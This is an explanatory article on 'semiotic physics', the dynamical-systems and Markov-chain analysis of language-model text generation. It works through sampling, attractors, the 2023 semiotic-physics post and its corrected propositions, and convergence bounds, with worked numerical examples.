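# Semiotic physics and the dynamical-systems analysis of language model text generation

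## What makes text generation a dynamical system?

Semiotic physics is a way of studying language models that treats the text they produce as the path of a system following a fixed law. The name dates from January 2023, when a group of AI alignment researchers proposed describing generated text in the vocabulary of dynamical systems. This branch of mathematics studies systems, such as pendulums, planets and insect populations, whose current state determines what they do next, or at least how likely each outcome is. A language model fits this description because people run it in a loop. The program computes probabilities for the next small piece of text, draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to its own input, and repeats. Most of the measurements and proofs about this process have since come from machine learning, control theory and nonlinear dynamics.

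### One step of generation

The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words such as "ing". Pakniyat (2026) writes out a complete step for GPT-2 small in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it runs on a laptop. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024, which is the most tokens it can take in at once.

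The program first turns each token of the text into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens for each token, a small network transforms each vector separately, and the layer adds both results to the existing vector. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. After the last layer, the program uses only the final token's hidden state. It takes the dot product of this vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, which gives 50,257 scores called logits.

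Logits can be any real numbers, so a further formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If z(y) is the logit of token y for the present text s, then

P(y | s) = exp(z(y)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and T is the temperature. Suppose that only three tokens are in play, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A low temperature favours the leader and a high one evens out the field. What matters for the odds between two tokens is the difference between their logits, the logit gap, divided by T.

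The next token is then drawn at random. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart, without aiming, at a line of length one cut into pieces, each as long as the probability of its token. If the most likely token has probability 0.45, the dart misses it 55% of the time. If the most likely token had probability 0.45 at each of ten steps in a row, only about one run in 2,900 would contain the most likely token at every step.

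The program appends the winning token, and if the window is already full the oldest token drops out. The whole rule fits on one line:

draw y from softmax(z(s)/T), then replace s with s followed by y.

Users can change how the next token is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, which is the limit of temperature sampling as T goes to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from them. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, commonly 0.9 to 0.95, so the set is small when one token is much more likely than the rest and large when many are plausible. Top-k and nucleus sampling exclude unlikely tokens because the chance of drawing at least one grows with the length of the text. If implausible tokens together have a 3% probability at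 each step, a run of 500 tokens avoids all of them with probability 0.97^500, about one in four million. Any that are drawn become part of the input for every later token.

The research often uses two measures of chance, surprisal and entropy. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability at the time it was drawn, and entropy is the expected surprisal before the draw. In the three-token example at T = 1, the tokens have surprisals of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the entropy is 0.83 nats. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy to 0.44 nats.

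### States and where they lead

A dynamical system consists of a state, a time and a rule that updates the state over time. The state must include everything that determines what comes next, or the probabilities of what comes next. For a marble rolling in a bowl, the state is its position and velocity, because a marble at a given position could be moving up or down. For a language model, the state is the whole text in the context window. The last token isn't enough, because "bank" has different likely continuations after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) set language models up this way in *What's the Magic Word?*, with token sequences as states. They point out that the text gets longer at every step, whereas the state of an ordinary mechanical system stays the same size. The growth stops once the window is full. For GPT-2 small, the number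 of different full windows is finite, though it has more than 4,800 digits.

In practice, the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. These stored results add nothing to the state. Pakniyat proves that, as long as the text fits in the context window, the text determines the stored results, and using them gives exactly the same logits as a fresh computation.

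A map is a deterministic rule that takes each state to one next state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states from a given start. For a language model, the trajectory is essentially the growing text. Under greedy decoding, the generation rule is a map, so the classical terms apply with little adjustment.

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, such as the marble at rest at the bottom of the bowl. A periodic orbit is a set of states that the system visits in the same order forever, as a traffic light does. Their counterparts in generated text are repetition loops, in which a token, phrase or sentence recurs. A text that repeats "very" reaches a strict fixed point only when "very" fills the context window, so that one copy drops out as another enters. Until then, the text grows by one word at each step, and only its recent end repeats.

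An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in, and its basin is the set of starting states from which trajectories end there. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, and the whole bowl is its basin. Two wells with a ridge between them have two attractors and two basins. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares a basin to the land that drains to one low point. Milnor's lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) give the example f(x) = x²(3 − 2x) on the numbers from 0 to 1, which has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. Applying the map repeatedly from 0.49 gives 0.485, 0.478 and so on toward 0, while the values from 0.51 rise toward 1. So 0 and 1 are attractors, the basin of each is the half of the interval on its side of ½, and ½ corresponds to the ridge between the wells.

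Milnor also records that evolutionary biologists objected to the word "attractor" because, to them, it implied a purposive force controlling the course of evolution. In mathematics, the word only describes where typical trajectories go. Likewise, finding an attractor in generated text shows where texts tend to end up but does not explain why.

The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which the distance between two nearby trajectories grows, or shrinks if the exponent is negative, as it is for two marbles settling in the same bowl. Consider the map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. Each step doubles a small difference, so the exponent is ln 2, about 0.69, and two starting values that differ by one millionth no longer track each other after about twenty steps. Mathematicians call trajectories chaotic when they stay within bounds, never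 settle into a repeating pattern, and have a positive exponent. Texts have no obvious measure of distance, so anyone who wants a Lyapunov exponent for text has to choose one first, such as the distance between hidden states, and the answer may depend on the choice.

### When the rule is random

Above temperature zero, the rule gives a probability for each possible next state instead of a single next state. A process whose next-state probabilities depend only on the present state is a Markov chain. For example, suppose that each day a working machine breaks down with probability 0.01 and a broken one is repaired with probability 0.2. In the long run the machine works about 95% of the time, whatever condition it started in. The long-run share of time spent in each state is the chain's stationary distribution.

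Text generation is a Markov chain if the state is the whole context window, but not if it is a single token. Aboulalaâ argues that the probabilities for the next token depend on everything in the window, so the next window depends only on the current one, while each token depends on many earlier tokens. This is partly a result of how we define the state, since almost any process becomes a Markov chain if its state includes enough of its past. Calling generation a Markov chain is informative only when we also ask where the chain goes and how long it stays there.

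Sampling lets one prompt lead to many trajectories, but all of the randomness can be moved into a list of numbers. *Heads or Tails* (2025), a paper on what it means for one system to simulate another, describes sampling as a deterministic function that takes the next-token probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. Given exact arithmetic, the prompt and the list of random numbers together fix the whole text, and a different list can give a different text from the same prompt. Two runs of the same prompt usually diverge because of the random numbers alone, so someone who changes a word of the prompt and sees a different text learns little about the effect of that change unless they know how much the texts would have differed anyway.

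Randomness also lets a system leave a set of states that would otherwise be an attractor. If someone keeps shaking a double well, a marble inside will stay in one well for a long time, then hop over the ridge and stay in the other. A set of states that holds a random process for a long time but not for ever is called a metastable set. The lecture *Statistical physics and beyond* characterises metastability by fast movement within each region and slow movement between regions. The machine's working condition is an example, since it lasts a hundred days on average but always ends.

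How long the marble stays in a well depends very steeply on the shaking. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) simulates a particle in a double well with a ridge of height 0.25 and noise of intensity 0.06. The particle rests for long periods near each bottom and hops quickly between them. By the formula that the physicist Hendrik Kramers published in 1940, the average wait grows like exp(height/noise), so halving the noise in this example would make the wait more than sixty times as long. An observer who watches too briefly can mistake such a well for a permanent trap. Experiments on language models have the same difficulty because every generated text has finite length.

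Under plain sampling, the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can break out of any repetition at each step, however unlikely that is. Top-k and nucleus sampling set the probabilities of discarded tokens to exactly zero, so if these include every token that would break the repetition, the model cannot break out at that step.

### Three clocks

The word "dynamics" appears in three literatures on language models, and a result from one is easily mistaken for a result about another. Farid describes them as three clocks that differ in what advances at each tick.

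| Clock | State | One tick | What a fixed point would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | The hidden states of all tokens in the text | One layer adds its update | Hidden states gathered in a single cluster |
| Training | The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | One small correction to the weights | Weights at a minimum of the training error |
| Generation | The text in the context window | One new token | One token repeated over and over |

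The clocks are nested. Each tick of generation contains a full run through the layers, and training supplies the weights that both of them use. During generation the weights do not move, which is why one can speak of a fixed law at all. (Where developers train a model on text that a model generated, generation does affect the law, but that is a different and slower process.)

Pakniyat criticizes work in control theory for routinely conflating the dynamics across layers with the dynamics across tokens, although the two systems have little in common. The pass through the layers is deterministic and takes between 6 and about 100 steps in the models Farid considers, which is too short for it to settle into any long-run behavior. Generation is random and has no fixed length.

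Results about clustering across a model's layers could be mistaken for results about text generation. Mathematicians have proved that in simplified models of attention, the hidden states of different tokens draw together as depth increases. Farid checked this on GPT-2, using a measure that is 1 when all of the hidden states point the same way. With random weights, it rises over the layers from 0.19 to 0.80, much as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it starts at 0.81 and stays between 0.76 and 0.87. Neither the theorem nor the measurement shows whether the text will fall into a loop, because that depends on which tokens the model generates. Semiotic physics studies how text develops as tokens are added, and the terms state, trajectory and attractor refer to that process when the subject is generated text.

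### Prompts, assistants and characters

An experimenter can intervene in a run by changing the state, with a different prompt or inserted text, or by changing the rule. Temperature and truncation change the rule from outside the network. Activation steering changes it inside the network by adding a vector to the hidden states at some layer while the model runs, which produces different logits for the same text.

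A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. A chat assistant is a base model that developers have trained further to answer users' messages in a fairly constant manner. Both generate text by the same rule, with different weights. In a conversation, unlike in a free run, some of the tokens come from the user. Bhargava and colleagues include this in their definition of the system. At each step, either the model generates the next token or someone outside supplies it, and the token goes at the end of the same text. Output from a search engine or another tool enters the text in the same way.

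The terms "simulator" and "simulacrum" come from the discussions among alignment researchers in which semiotic physics began. The simulator is the model that generates the text, and a simulacrum is a character or thing that appears in it. If a model writes a quarrel between two sailors, the sailors are simulacra and the model is the simulator. A sailor has no state apart from the text and what the network computes from it, so calling the character stable is a claim about trajectories. It means that after a disturbance, such as an interruption or an insult, the sailor still speaks as before in most of the texts that follow.

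## What did the original semiotic physics work claim and measure?

The ideas of a simulator and its simulacra come from "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous alignment researcher janus published in September 2022. Writers on AI risk had long sorted imagined future systems into types such as the oracle, which only answers questions, and the agent, which pursues goals. According to *janus simulators*, an account of the essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus held that GPT fits none of these types. It continues whatever text it receives, and the oracles and agents are characters it can write. janus also compared GPT to the laws of physics, which are fixed but give different outcomes from different starting conditions. People worked out those laws by observing outcomes, and someone who studies enough generated texts might likewise infer the law that produces them.

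A group of alignment researchers spent several months discussing the essay in a seminar. They hoped one day to set up simulations that would reliably produce useful safety research, and they thought this required a theory of what such simulations do. On 3 January 2023 Jan Hendrik Kirchner, posting as Jan K, published "Semiotic physics" on behalf of the group. It opens with a comic story written by GPT, in which a frantic Google employee phones a lawyer at night because the company's chatbot wants legal representation. Nobody could explain why the model wrote that story and not another, which features of the prompt predicted it, or how to change those features. Saying that the sampler happened to draw those tokens explains very little, so Kirchner and the others looked for a better answer in the mathematics of dynamical systems.

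They published the post as an exploratory draft. A language model wrote parts of it from summaries of a seminar transcript and, according to janus, also came up with some of the propositions and proof sketches. Readers soon found that both propositions were wrong as stated. Kirchner took full responsibility and posted corrected versions on 21 February. By then metasemi, who had debated the draft with Kirchner, had written a short explanation of the idea, *A note on 'semiotic physics'* (2023).

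### Definitions, and a dispute over the state

Kirchner starts from a set of tokens and describes text generation with four definitions. A trajectory is a finite sequence of tokens. The transition rule, which in a language model is the network together with the softmax, assigns a probability to every possible next token given a trajectory. The sampling procedure picks one token from those with a probability above zero. The evolution operator, ψ, appends that token to the trajectory, and applying ψ repeatedly generates text. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "and" has probability 0.1 after "cat", "a" has 0.2 after "cat and", and "dog" has 0.05 after "cat and a", then "cat" continues as "cat and a dog" with probability 0.001.

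This is the generation loop in other notation, except that Kirchner called the single token the state and the sequence the trajectory. Several commenters objected that the whole sequence should be the state, and one added that using single tokens makes the mathematics much harder because the process is no longer a Markov chain. Kirchner's own formulas support the objection, since the operator ψ maps whole texts to whole texts, which makes texts the states. A footnote also counts GPT-2's possible states as full context windows, not tokens.

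Kirchner replied that defining the state as a single token made the mathematics cleaner, and compared this to mechanics. Kirchner wrote that the state is the position, both in systems where the next position depends only on the present one and in systems where it also depends on the direction of travel. In mechanics, however, a marble's state includes its velocity, just as a text's state includes its earlier words.

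Another commenter thought that even the text was the wrong choice of state if the model is supposed to simulate a situation. A story about a princess that never mentions the colour of her dress shows only part of the scene, so the commenter called the text a rendering of a state. There may also be no single complete scene behind the text, since the dress may have no colour until someone asks, and the answer then narrows down the possible scenes. But a user can also mention a red dress after the model has written a blue one, and it is unclear what a simulation of a single world should do then. The commenter concluded that GPT can act as a simulator but is not one.

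Kirchner's group had made much the same point about the missing colour in a footnote, noting that details that would already be fixed in real life, such as a character's intentions or past, often come into being only when the model samples them. Two runs from the same story can give the princess a blue dress and a green one, so the colour was not part of what the runs had in common. This favours treating the text, rather than the scene, as the state. The text determines the next-token probabilities exactly, whereas a scene is a reader's or a network's summary of the text, and experiments would have to test whether such a summary predicts the continuation equally well.

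Kirchner describes a simulacrum, or character, as something that a particular trajectory brings about, but the same character can appear in many texts, and one text can contain several characters. One commenter therefore argued that it takes many trajectories to give an adequate picture of a simulacrum. metasemi's note likewise gives characters their own trajectories, separate from that of the text they appear in.

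### Coin flips from a language model

The experiment in the post used ada, a small OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation. Kirchner had it write coin flips as a string of the tokens "0" for tails and "1" for heads, and set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero. One plot showed the probability that a sequence ends in 0 or in 1, as a function of its length. Sequences ended in 0 much more often, so the simulated coin was not fair. The flips were not independent either, because the probability of heads depended on the previous flips.

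A second plot showed the probability of the most likely single sequence at each length. For a fair coin, every sequence of 20 flips has a probability of about one in a million. The probability of ada's most likely sequence fell far more slowly with length, because the sequence repeated a single token, and after four or five identical flips the model gave the next repetition a probability close to one. For example, if the first five flips each had probability 0.5 and the next fifteen each had 0.99, the run of 20 zeros would have a probability of about 0.027, or one in 37.

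Restricting the output to two tokens preserves the odds between them but removes every other way to end a run, such as a new line or a comment on the dull results. If the model gave "0" a probability of 0.06 and "1" a probability of 0.02, the restricted probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.25. The experiment therefore shows that repetition makes further repetition more likely in ada, but not how often an unrestricted model gets stuck or how it gets out. Kirchner wrote that the same principle applies to other models, but the plotted data come from ada alone.

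### The first proposition

Both propositions concern what Kirchner calls token bridges, sequences that lead from one token to another. For example, "cat and a dog" and "cat versus a dog" are both bridges from "cat" to "dog". According to the January version of Proposition 1, the probability of a bridge between two fixed tokens always falls as the bridge gets longer, and tends to zero.

One commenter refuted the first half with a counting sequence. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 is shorter than the full count from 1 to 10, but almost any language model would give it a lower probability, because the 8 and 9 make the 10 likely. Kirchner's correction drops the fixed end token and considers only adding one token to the end of a text. This multiplies the text's probability by a number no greater than one, so the probability cannot rise.

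The limit needed a different correction, because a product of infinitely many numbers below one need not be zero. Suppose that after n zeros in a row, where n is at least two, a model produces another zero with probability 1 − 1/n². Once there are two zeros, the probability that the run continues forever is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which is exactly one half. The commenter who raised the point used 1 − 1/n^1.001, which approaches one much more slowly and gives a product of only about 10^−434, which is still not zero. With 1 − 1/n, the product would be zero.

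Kirchner therefore added a condition called non-degeneracy, which requires some fixed ε above zero such that, after almost any text, no token has a probability above 1 − ε. A text of B tokens then has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^B, which goes to zero as B grows. With ε = 0.01, no particular text of 1,000 tokens can have a probability above about 0.00004.

A language model with a finite context window meets the condition in exact arithmetic under plain sampling. It has finitely many possible windows, and the softmax never gives any token a probability of one, so the largest probability it can give a token is below one. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can break the condition, because it rounds a number within about 3 × 10^−8 of one to exactly one. Kirchner's appeal to finite precision assumed that the computer rounds every probability to something below one. Nucleus sampling breaks the condition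 at much lower probabilities. With a cutoff of 0.9, once a repeating token reaches probability 0.9, the sampler excludes every other token and picks it with certainty. Kirchner concedes in his notes that a model in a very strong loop may violate the condition.

Even where the proposition holds, it has little to do with language, because it is equally true of a fair coin, a loaded die, or any other process whose next output never becomes certain.

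### The second proposition and a fair coin

Proposition 2 concerns the probability of getting from "cat" to "dog" in a given number of steps. This is the sum of the probabilities of all the bridges between them. With 50,257 tokens and only two free places in the middle, there are about 2.5 billion bridges. Kirchner borrowed a shortcut from large deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. A rare event usually happens in the most likely of the ways it could, so the most likely bridge might be enough to estimate the whole sum.

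For a bridge s of B tokens, Kirchner defines the average action J(s) as −(1/B) times the sum of the logarithms of its step probabilities. This is the average surprisal per token. The corrected proposition states that, as B grows,

(1/B) ln P(all bridges of length B) → −(smallest J among those bridges).

The total probability P would then be roughly exp(−B × smallest J), so estimating it would require finding only the text with the smallest J, instead of computing an impossible sum.

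The proposition's formula fails for a fair coin. The bridges of B flips that start with heads and end with tails have a total probability of one quarter at every length, because only the first and last flips are fixed. The left side of the formula is therefore (1/B) ln(1/4), which goes to zero as B grows. On the right side, every flip has a surprisal of ln 2, so every bridge has an average action of about 0.69, and the formula gives a limit of −0.69. The proposition thus implies that the total probability shrinks like 2^−B, which is about one in a million at 20 flips, while the true value is one in four.

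The last step of the proof is wrong because it overlooks that the number of bridges grows with length. Kirchner factors out the most likely bridge and argues that the contribution of all the others vanishes, since each is less likely and the gap grows with length. With 20 flips of a fair coin, there are 262,144 bridges, each with a probability of one in 1,048,576, and their total probability is one quarter. These bridges are also equally likely, so none is less likely than the one factored out. The term that Kirchner discards is (1/B) ln 2^(B−2), which tends to ln 2 and cancels the −ln 2 exactly. The written proof also gives that term the wrong sign.

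A correct version has to account for the number of bridges as well as the probability of each. Suppose that about exp(B × h(a)) bridges have an average action close to a, where h(a) is an entropy, the growth rate of the number of bridges. Each has probability exp(−B × a), so together they contribute about exp(B × (h(a) − a)). For long bridges, the total is determined mainly by the value of a that makes h(a) − a largest. The bridges that contribute most to the total need not be the most likely ones individually. With a coin that gives tails 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all tails, with a probability of about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with ten heads is billions of times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion of them, and together they have a probability of 0.13.

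For the ada coin, Kirchner plotted the two sides of the formula and reported that they agreed, which locking explains. If a model repeats a zero with probability 0.99, the sequence of all zeros has an average action of only about 0.01, so the formula is off by 0.01 rather than 0.69. The proposition nearly holds when a single text has most of the probability, and it fails for a process whose next step stays uncertain. Kirchner's suggestion to apply it to the event "tails in the third position" fails for the same reason, since a fair coin gives that event a probability of one half however long the sequence.

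Commenters on the January version had nearly made this objection, though without the fair coin. One expected that a thousand tokens after "This", the probability of any token would be near its overall frequency in text, which does not shrink with distance. The same commenter asked why the formula corrected for length only by dividing by it, when some systems need an exponential correction, and the February proof did not resolve this.

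### Meaning, distance and the "attractor sequence"

Most people care about what a text means rather than which tokens it contains, so Kirchner adds two functions. One maps each text to a point in a space of meanings, and the other measures the distance between two points. In practice, the first is an embedding model, such as those in the Python package sentence_transformers, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Kirchner admits that this might be circular, because the embedding model is itself a neural network trained on language.

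Kirchner used this distance to introduce Lyapunov exponents, which for a language model would measure how quickly it "loses track of" its input. He expected a low exponent for a text that begins like a news bulletin, "Good evening, this is the 9 o'clock", an even lower one for the opening of a Shakespeare poem, and a high one for a story that the model writes from a random string of characters. He left the measurement to others, suggesting that they run the same prompt many times with different random seeds and estimate the exponents from the spread.

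The textbook definition of the Lyapunov exponent is hard to apply to text because it concerns trajectories that start arbitrarily close together, and two different texts differ by at least one token. Measuring the exponent from distances also requires resetting the separation every few steps, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chaos*. Runs with different seeds drift apart anyway, so their spread alone does not give an exponent.

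The word "attractor" also changed its meaning. Kirchner calls a sequence an attractor sequence if small changes at the start do not lead to substantially different continuations and the Lyapunov exponent is negative. The examples include paraphrased instructions that get the same response and attempts to get around ChatGPT's rules that all end in "I am a language model trained by OpenAI". The second example fits the ordinary idea of an attractor fairly well, but insensitivity to small changes is a different property from approach to a set. If someone asks a model to count upward from one, the wording of the request hardly affects the numbers, but the text never settles anywhere. Conversely, some attractors are chaotic. Trajectories approach them from all around, but any two that start close together on such an attractor separate exponentially, as the online textbook ChaosBook describes. Kirchner's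 definitions rule out chaotic attractors, because they make a chaotic sequence the opposite of an attractor sequence, with a positive exponent.

A commenter found this symmetry odd for another reason. It makes sense to look for the cause of attraction where texts end up, but the cause of chaos should lie at the start, before their paths diverge.

The third kind is the absorbing sequence, a text that the system cannot easily escape from, such as a prompt that repeats one token many times. In Markov chain theory, a process never leaves an absorbing state. Kirchner's definition only requires that escape be difficult, so it is closer to that of a metastable set. It may be the most useful of the definitions, since one can estimate the chance of escape by sampling. The group also hoped that classical results such as Poincaré's recurrence theorem and the Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser theorem would carry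 over.

### Laws of narrative

Kirchner's group drew its proposed laws of semiotic physics from linguistics and the theatre. The first candidates were the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more, avoid saying what they believe false, be relevant, and be clear. If a prompt mentions two bottles of wine on the table, the model should be unlikely to mention three later, even though "there are two bottles" is strictly true of a table with three. If a trusted friend in the story reports rain, the model should be unlikely to write that the weather is dry.

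Another candidate was Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun in the first act must go off in a later one. Under this rule, the wine bottles should turn out to matter, and a person could steer a story by placing the right objects in it. Dramatic tension and tragedy could work against such steering. In the group's example, a prompt describes brilliant researchers who set out to solve AI alignment. The prompt's writer might hope for a working solution, but a well-made story might need an overlooked flaw that leads to disaster.

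The group acknowledged that these laws are only rules of thumb and warned against relying on them where safety is at stake. A con artist in a story, for example, has reason to be unclear. A bigger weakness is that the laws can predict opposite outcomes, and nobody has specified their relative strengths. The researchers' success could be attributed to the prompt and their failure to the pull toward tragedy, so the laws fit either ending. Each law does make predictions on its own. An experimenter could generate several hundred endings to a story with a gun in the first paragraph and several hundred without, then count the shootings. Little later work has tested the conjectures this way.

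### Is it semiotic, and is it physics?

Readers also criticized the name. In a comment on metasemi's note, ejb, a doctoral student in computational cognitive science, asked why the project was not simply computational linguistics. Semiotics is the study of signs of all kinds, including pictures and gestures, but a language model receives everything as text tokens. The seminar's analyses also used none of the distinctions that semiotics draws between kinds of sign. Another reader thought the word "semiotics" had become so general that it meant little, and would have called the project the complex dynamics of transformers, after the type of network that language models use.

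Metasemi regards tokens as signs because people experience the generated text as meaningful. The note compares tokens to elementary particles, and stories and characters to the larger things that particles make up, such as stars and snails. In reply to ejb, metasemi explained that "physics" pointed to a lower level of analysis than linguistics, more like the study of firing neurons than of grammar, and conceded that this hardly justified "semiotic". ejb's view shifted a little toward "semiotic", which ejb found easier to justify than "physics" because models that also take in images blur the line between words and pictures.

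The note also warns against taking the comparison literally. A model will write about Harry Potter's spells as readily as about a suspension bridge, so the laws of its texts do not approximate the laws of nature. Some readers wondered whether this would change if a model predicted text so well that it simulated human writers atom by atom. metasemi thought it would not. Someone given a large body of text, without knowing whether a human or such a model wrote it, would explain it by what the words mean. The equations of quantum mechanics would in principle account for the text in either case, but they would be useless for explaining it.

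The most substantial objection to the physics analogy came from a commenter on the original post. Physicists often have a simple rule and want to know what complicated patterns it produces when it runs for a long time. A language model's rule is the entire trained network, which is already complicated, and the patterns it produces may not be much more so. Kirchner's group had noted the same contrast in a footnote comparing the network with the Schrödinger equation. The commenter concluded that researchers should study the network itself, and doubted that observing its output would give deep insight into how it thinks, though Lyapunov exponents might still become useful tools. The exception was that the dynamics of the text would matter more if models came to do more of their thinking in it, through long written chains of reasoning or in groups that exchange messages.

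## What follows from treating a language model as a Markov chain?

Kirchner's group hoped that theorems about dynamical systems would apply to generated text. Theorems about finite Markov chains do apply exactly, if the state is the whole context window. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a blog post from March 2023, described GPT-3 as such a chain, and *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proved what this description implies about long-run behavior. These theorems are correct but reveal very little about runs of realistic length. For those, it is more useful to ask which sets of texts a run stays in, and for how long.

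### The transition matrix

Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and K the length of the window. The states are all texts of one to K tokens, so there are V + V² + … + V^K states. *Transformers as Markov processes*, a post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, checks the conditions for a Markov chain one by one. It adds that with single tokens as the states, the process is a Markov chain of order K, because the next token depends on the last K tokens.

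The transition matrix has a row for each current text and a column for each possible next one. Suppose the only tokens are 0 and 1 and the window holds three tokens. Then there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The text 0 can become 00 or 01, and 01 can become 010 or 011. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest, so 011 becomes 110 or 111. It cannot become 000 in one step, because its last two tokens stay. Each row therefore has two entries above zero, for a total of 28 among the matrix's 196 entries.

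GPT-3 has a window of 2,048 tokens, which allows about 10^9628 different full windows. The transition matrix between them is too large to write down, but almost every entry is zero, and one pass of the network gives any single row.

### A single long-run distribution

A text shorter than the window never comes back, because the text only grows. Once the window is full, the model can get from any window to any other in K steps, because K steps replace every token and the softmax gives every possible next token a positive probability. The full windows thus form one recurrent class, a set of states that the chain never leaves and within which it can get from any state to any other. A window filled with a single repeated token can also follow itself, so the chain cannot be forced to cycle through groups of windows in a fixed order. By standard theory, the chain then has exactly one stationary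 distribution, and its distribution over windows converges to it from every prompt.

Zekri and colleagues also bound the speed of approach. Let ε be the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in exactly K steps. After n tokens, with n at least K, the probability of being in any given state differs from its stationary value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down. Their analysis excludes recurrent networks, which carry a vector forward from token to token and have no fixed window.

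The smallest interesting case has two tokens, A and B, and a window of one. Suppose the model writes A again after A with probability 0.9, and B again after B with probability 0.8. In the long run, moves from A to B must balance moves from B to A. If a is the long-run share of A, then 0.1 × a = 0.2 × (1 − a), so a = 2/3. At each step, the difference between the probability of A and 2/3 is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, the second eigenvalue of the matrix (the largest is always 1). Here ε is 0.1, so the bound is multiplied by 0.8 per step, close to the actual 0.7.

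Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. After A, the probability of another A becomes 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

| Temperature | A follows A | B follows B | Long-run share of A | Second eigenvalue | Steps from B until the probability of A is within 0.01 of its long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 60 |
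| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 5 |

Temperature changes both the distribution that the chain approaches and how fast it gets there. Zekri and colleagues found a large effect on speed in a small GPT-type network with the 14 states described above. They trained it on a sequence of 40 digits in which each digit is 0 if the previous three have an even sum and 1 otherwise. They then ran the network on every possible text to get the whole transition matrix. The chain took 300 steps to converge at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps.

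The training rule explains why the effect is so large. If the network followed the rule exactly, the eight windows would form four closed circuits: 000 and 111 would each repeat, 010 and 101 would alternate, and the other four would cycle in the order 001, 011, 110, 100. A run changes circuit exactly when the network writes a wrong digit. Suppose a wrong digit has probability 0.01 at temperature 1. A run would then change circuit about once in 100 tokens at that temperature, about once in 11 tokens at temperature 2, and about once in ten billion at 0.2.

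Reaching the stationary distribution does not imply that a model will enter a deterministic loop of repetitions, as Zekri and colleagues suggest it should. The stationary distribution gives the probability of each state, and an individual run keeps moving among the states. In the two-token example at temperature 1, a B follows one A in ten however long the run has lasted. The toy network even shows the opposite pattern, repeating one circuit longest at low temperature, where it is slowest to reach the stationary distribution.

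### How long is the long run?

GPT-2 has a window of 1,024 tokens, so there are about 10^4814 possible full windows. From any one of them, the probabilities of all possible windows 1,024 tokens later add up to one, so the smallest is at most 10^−4814. With an ε that small, the bound takes more than 10^4816 tokens to fall to one half. A computer producing a billion tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^27.

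The bound also applies to the probability of one window at a time. The average stationary probability of a window is 10^−4814, so an estimate that is only accurate to within one in a million is uninformative. In a plot comparing the toy network with three large language models, Zekri and colleagues set ε to 10^−6, a value that no model with GPT-2's vocabulary and window could have.

This doesn't prove that real models converge slowly, because the bound can greatly overestimate convergence time. A model that chose every token with equal probability would reach its stationary distribution after exactly 1,024 tokens. Its ε would be as large as possible, yet the bound would still require more than 10^4816 tokens. The theorem guarantees eventual convergence but doesn't establish whether a real model needs a thousand tokens or more than anyone could generate.

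### Sets that hold a run for a while

The *Remarks* post gives several examples of windows that a model is unlikely to leave. One is a window of 2,048 zeros. Another is "the dog and the dog and", repeated until the window is full, which makes the model cycle through three windows. A third is a long string of random-looking zeros and ones. The post calls such sets absorbing, but they are metastable, because under plain sampling the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability and the model can always leave.

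Like a window full of "very", the window of zeros stays the same when another zero enters and the oldest drops out, so the chance of a different token is the same at every step. If that chance is one in 10,000, the run will last another 10,000 tokens on average, however long it has already lasted.

A metastable set can have a settled distribution of its own. Suppose we add a third token, C, to the two-token model at temperature 1, and C leads to a different kind of text. C has probability 0.01 after either A or B, and we multiply the other probabilities by 0.99. Among runs that have not yet written C, the share in state A comes within 0.01 of two thirds after 12 steps, whereas a run takes 100 steps on average to write C. Mathematicians call this distribution quasi-stationary because it stays the same from step to step among the runs that remain in the set. The distribution is useful here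 because runs settle much faster than they leave. If C had probability 0.5, most runs would leave before they settled.

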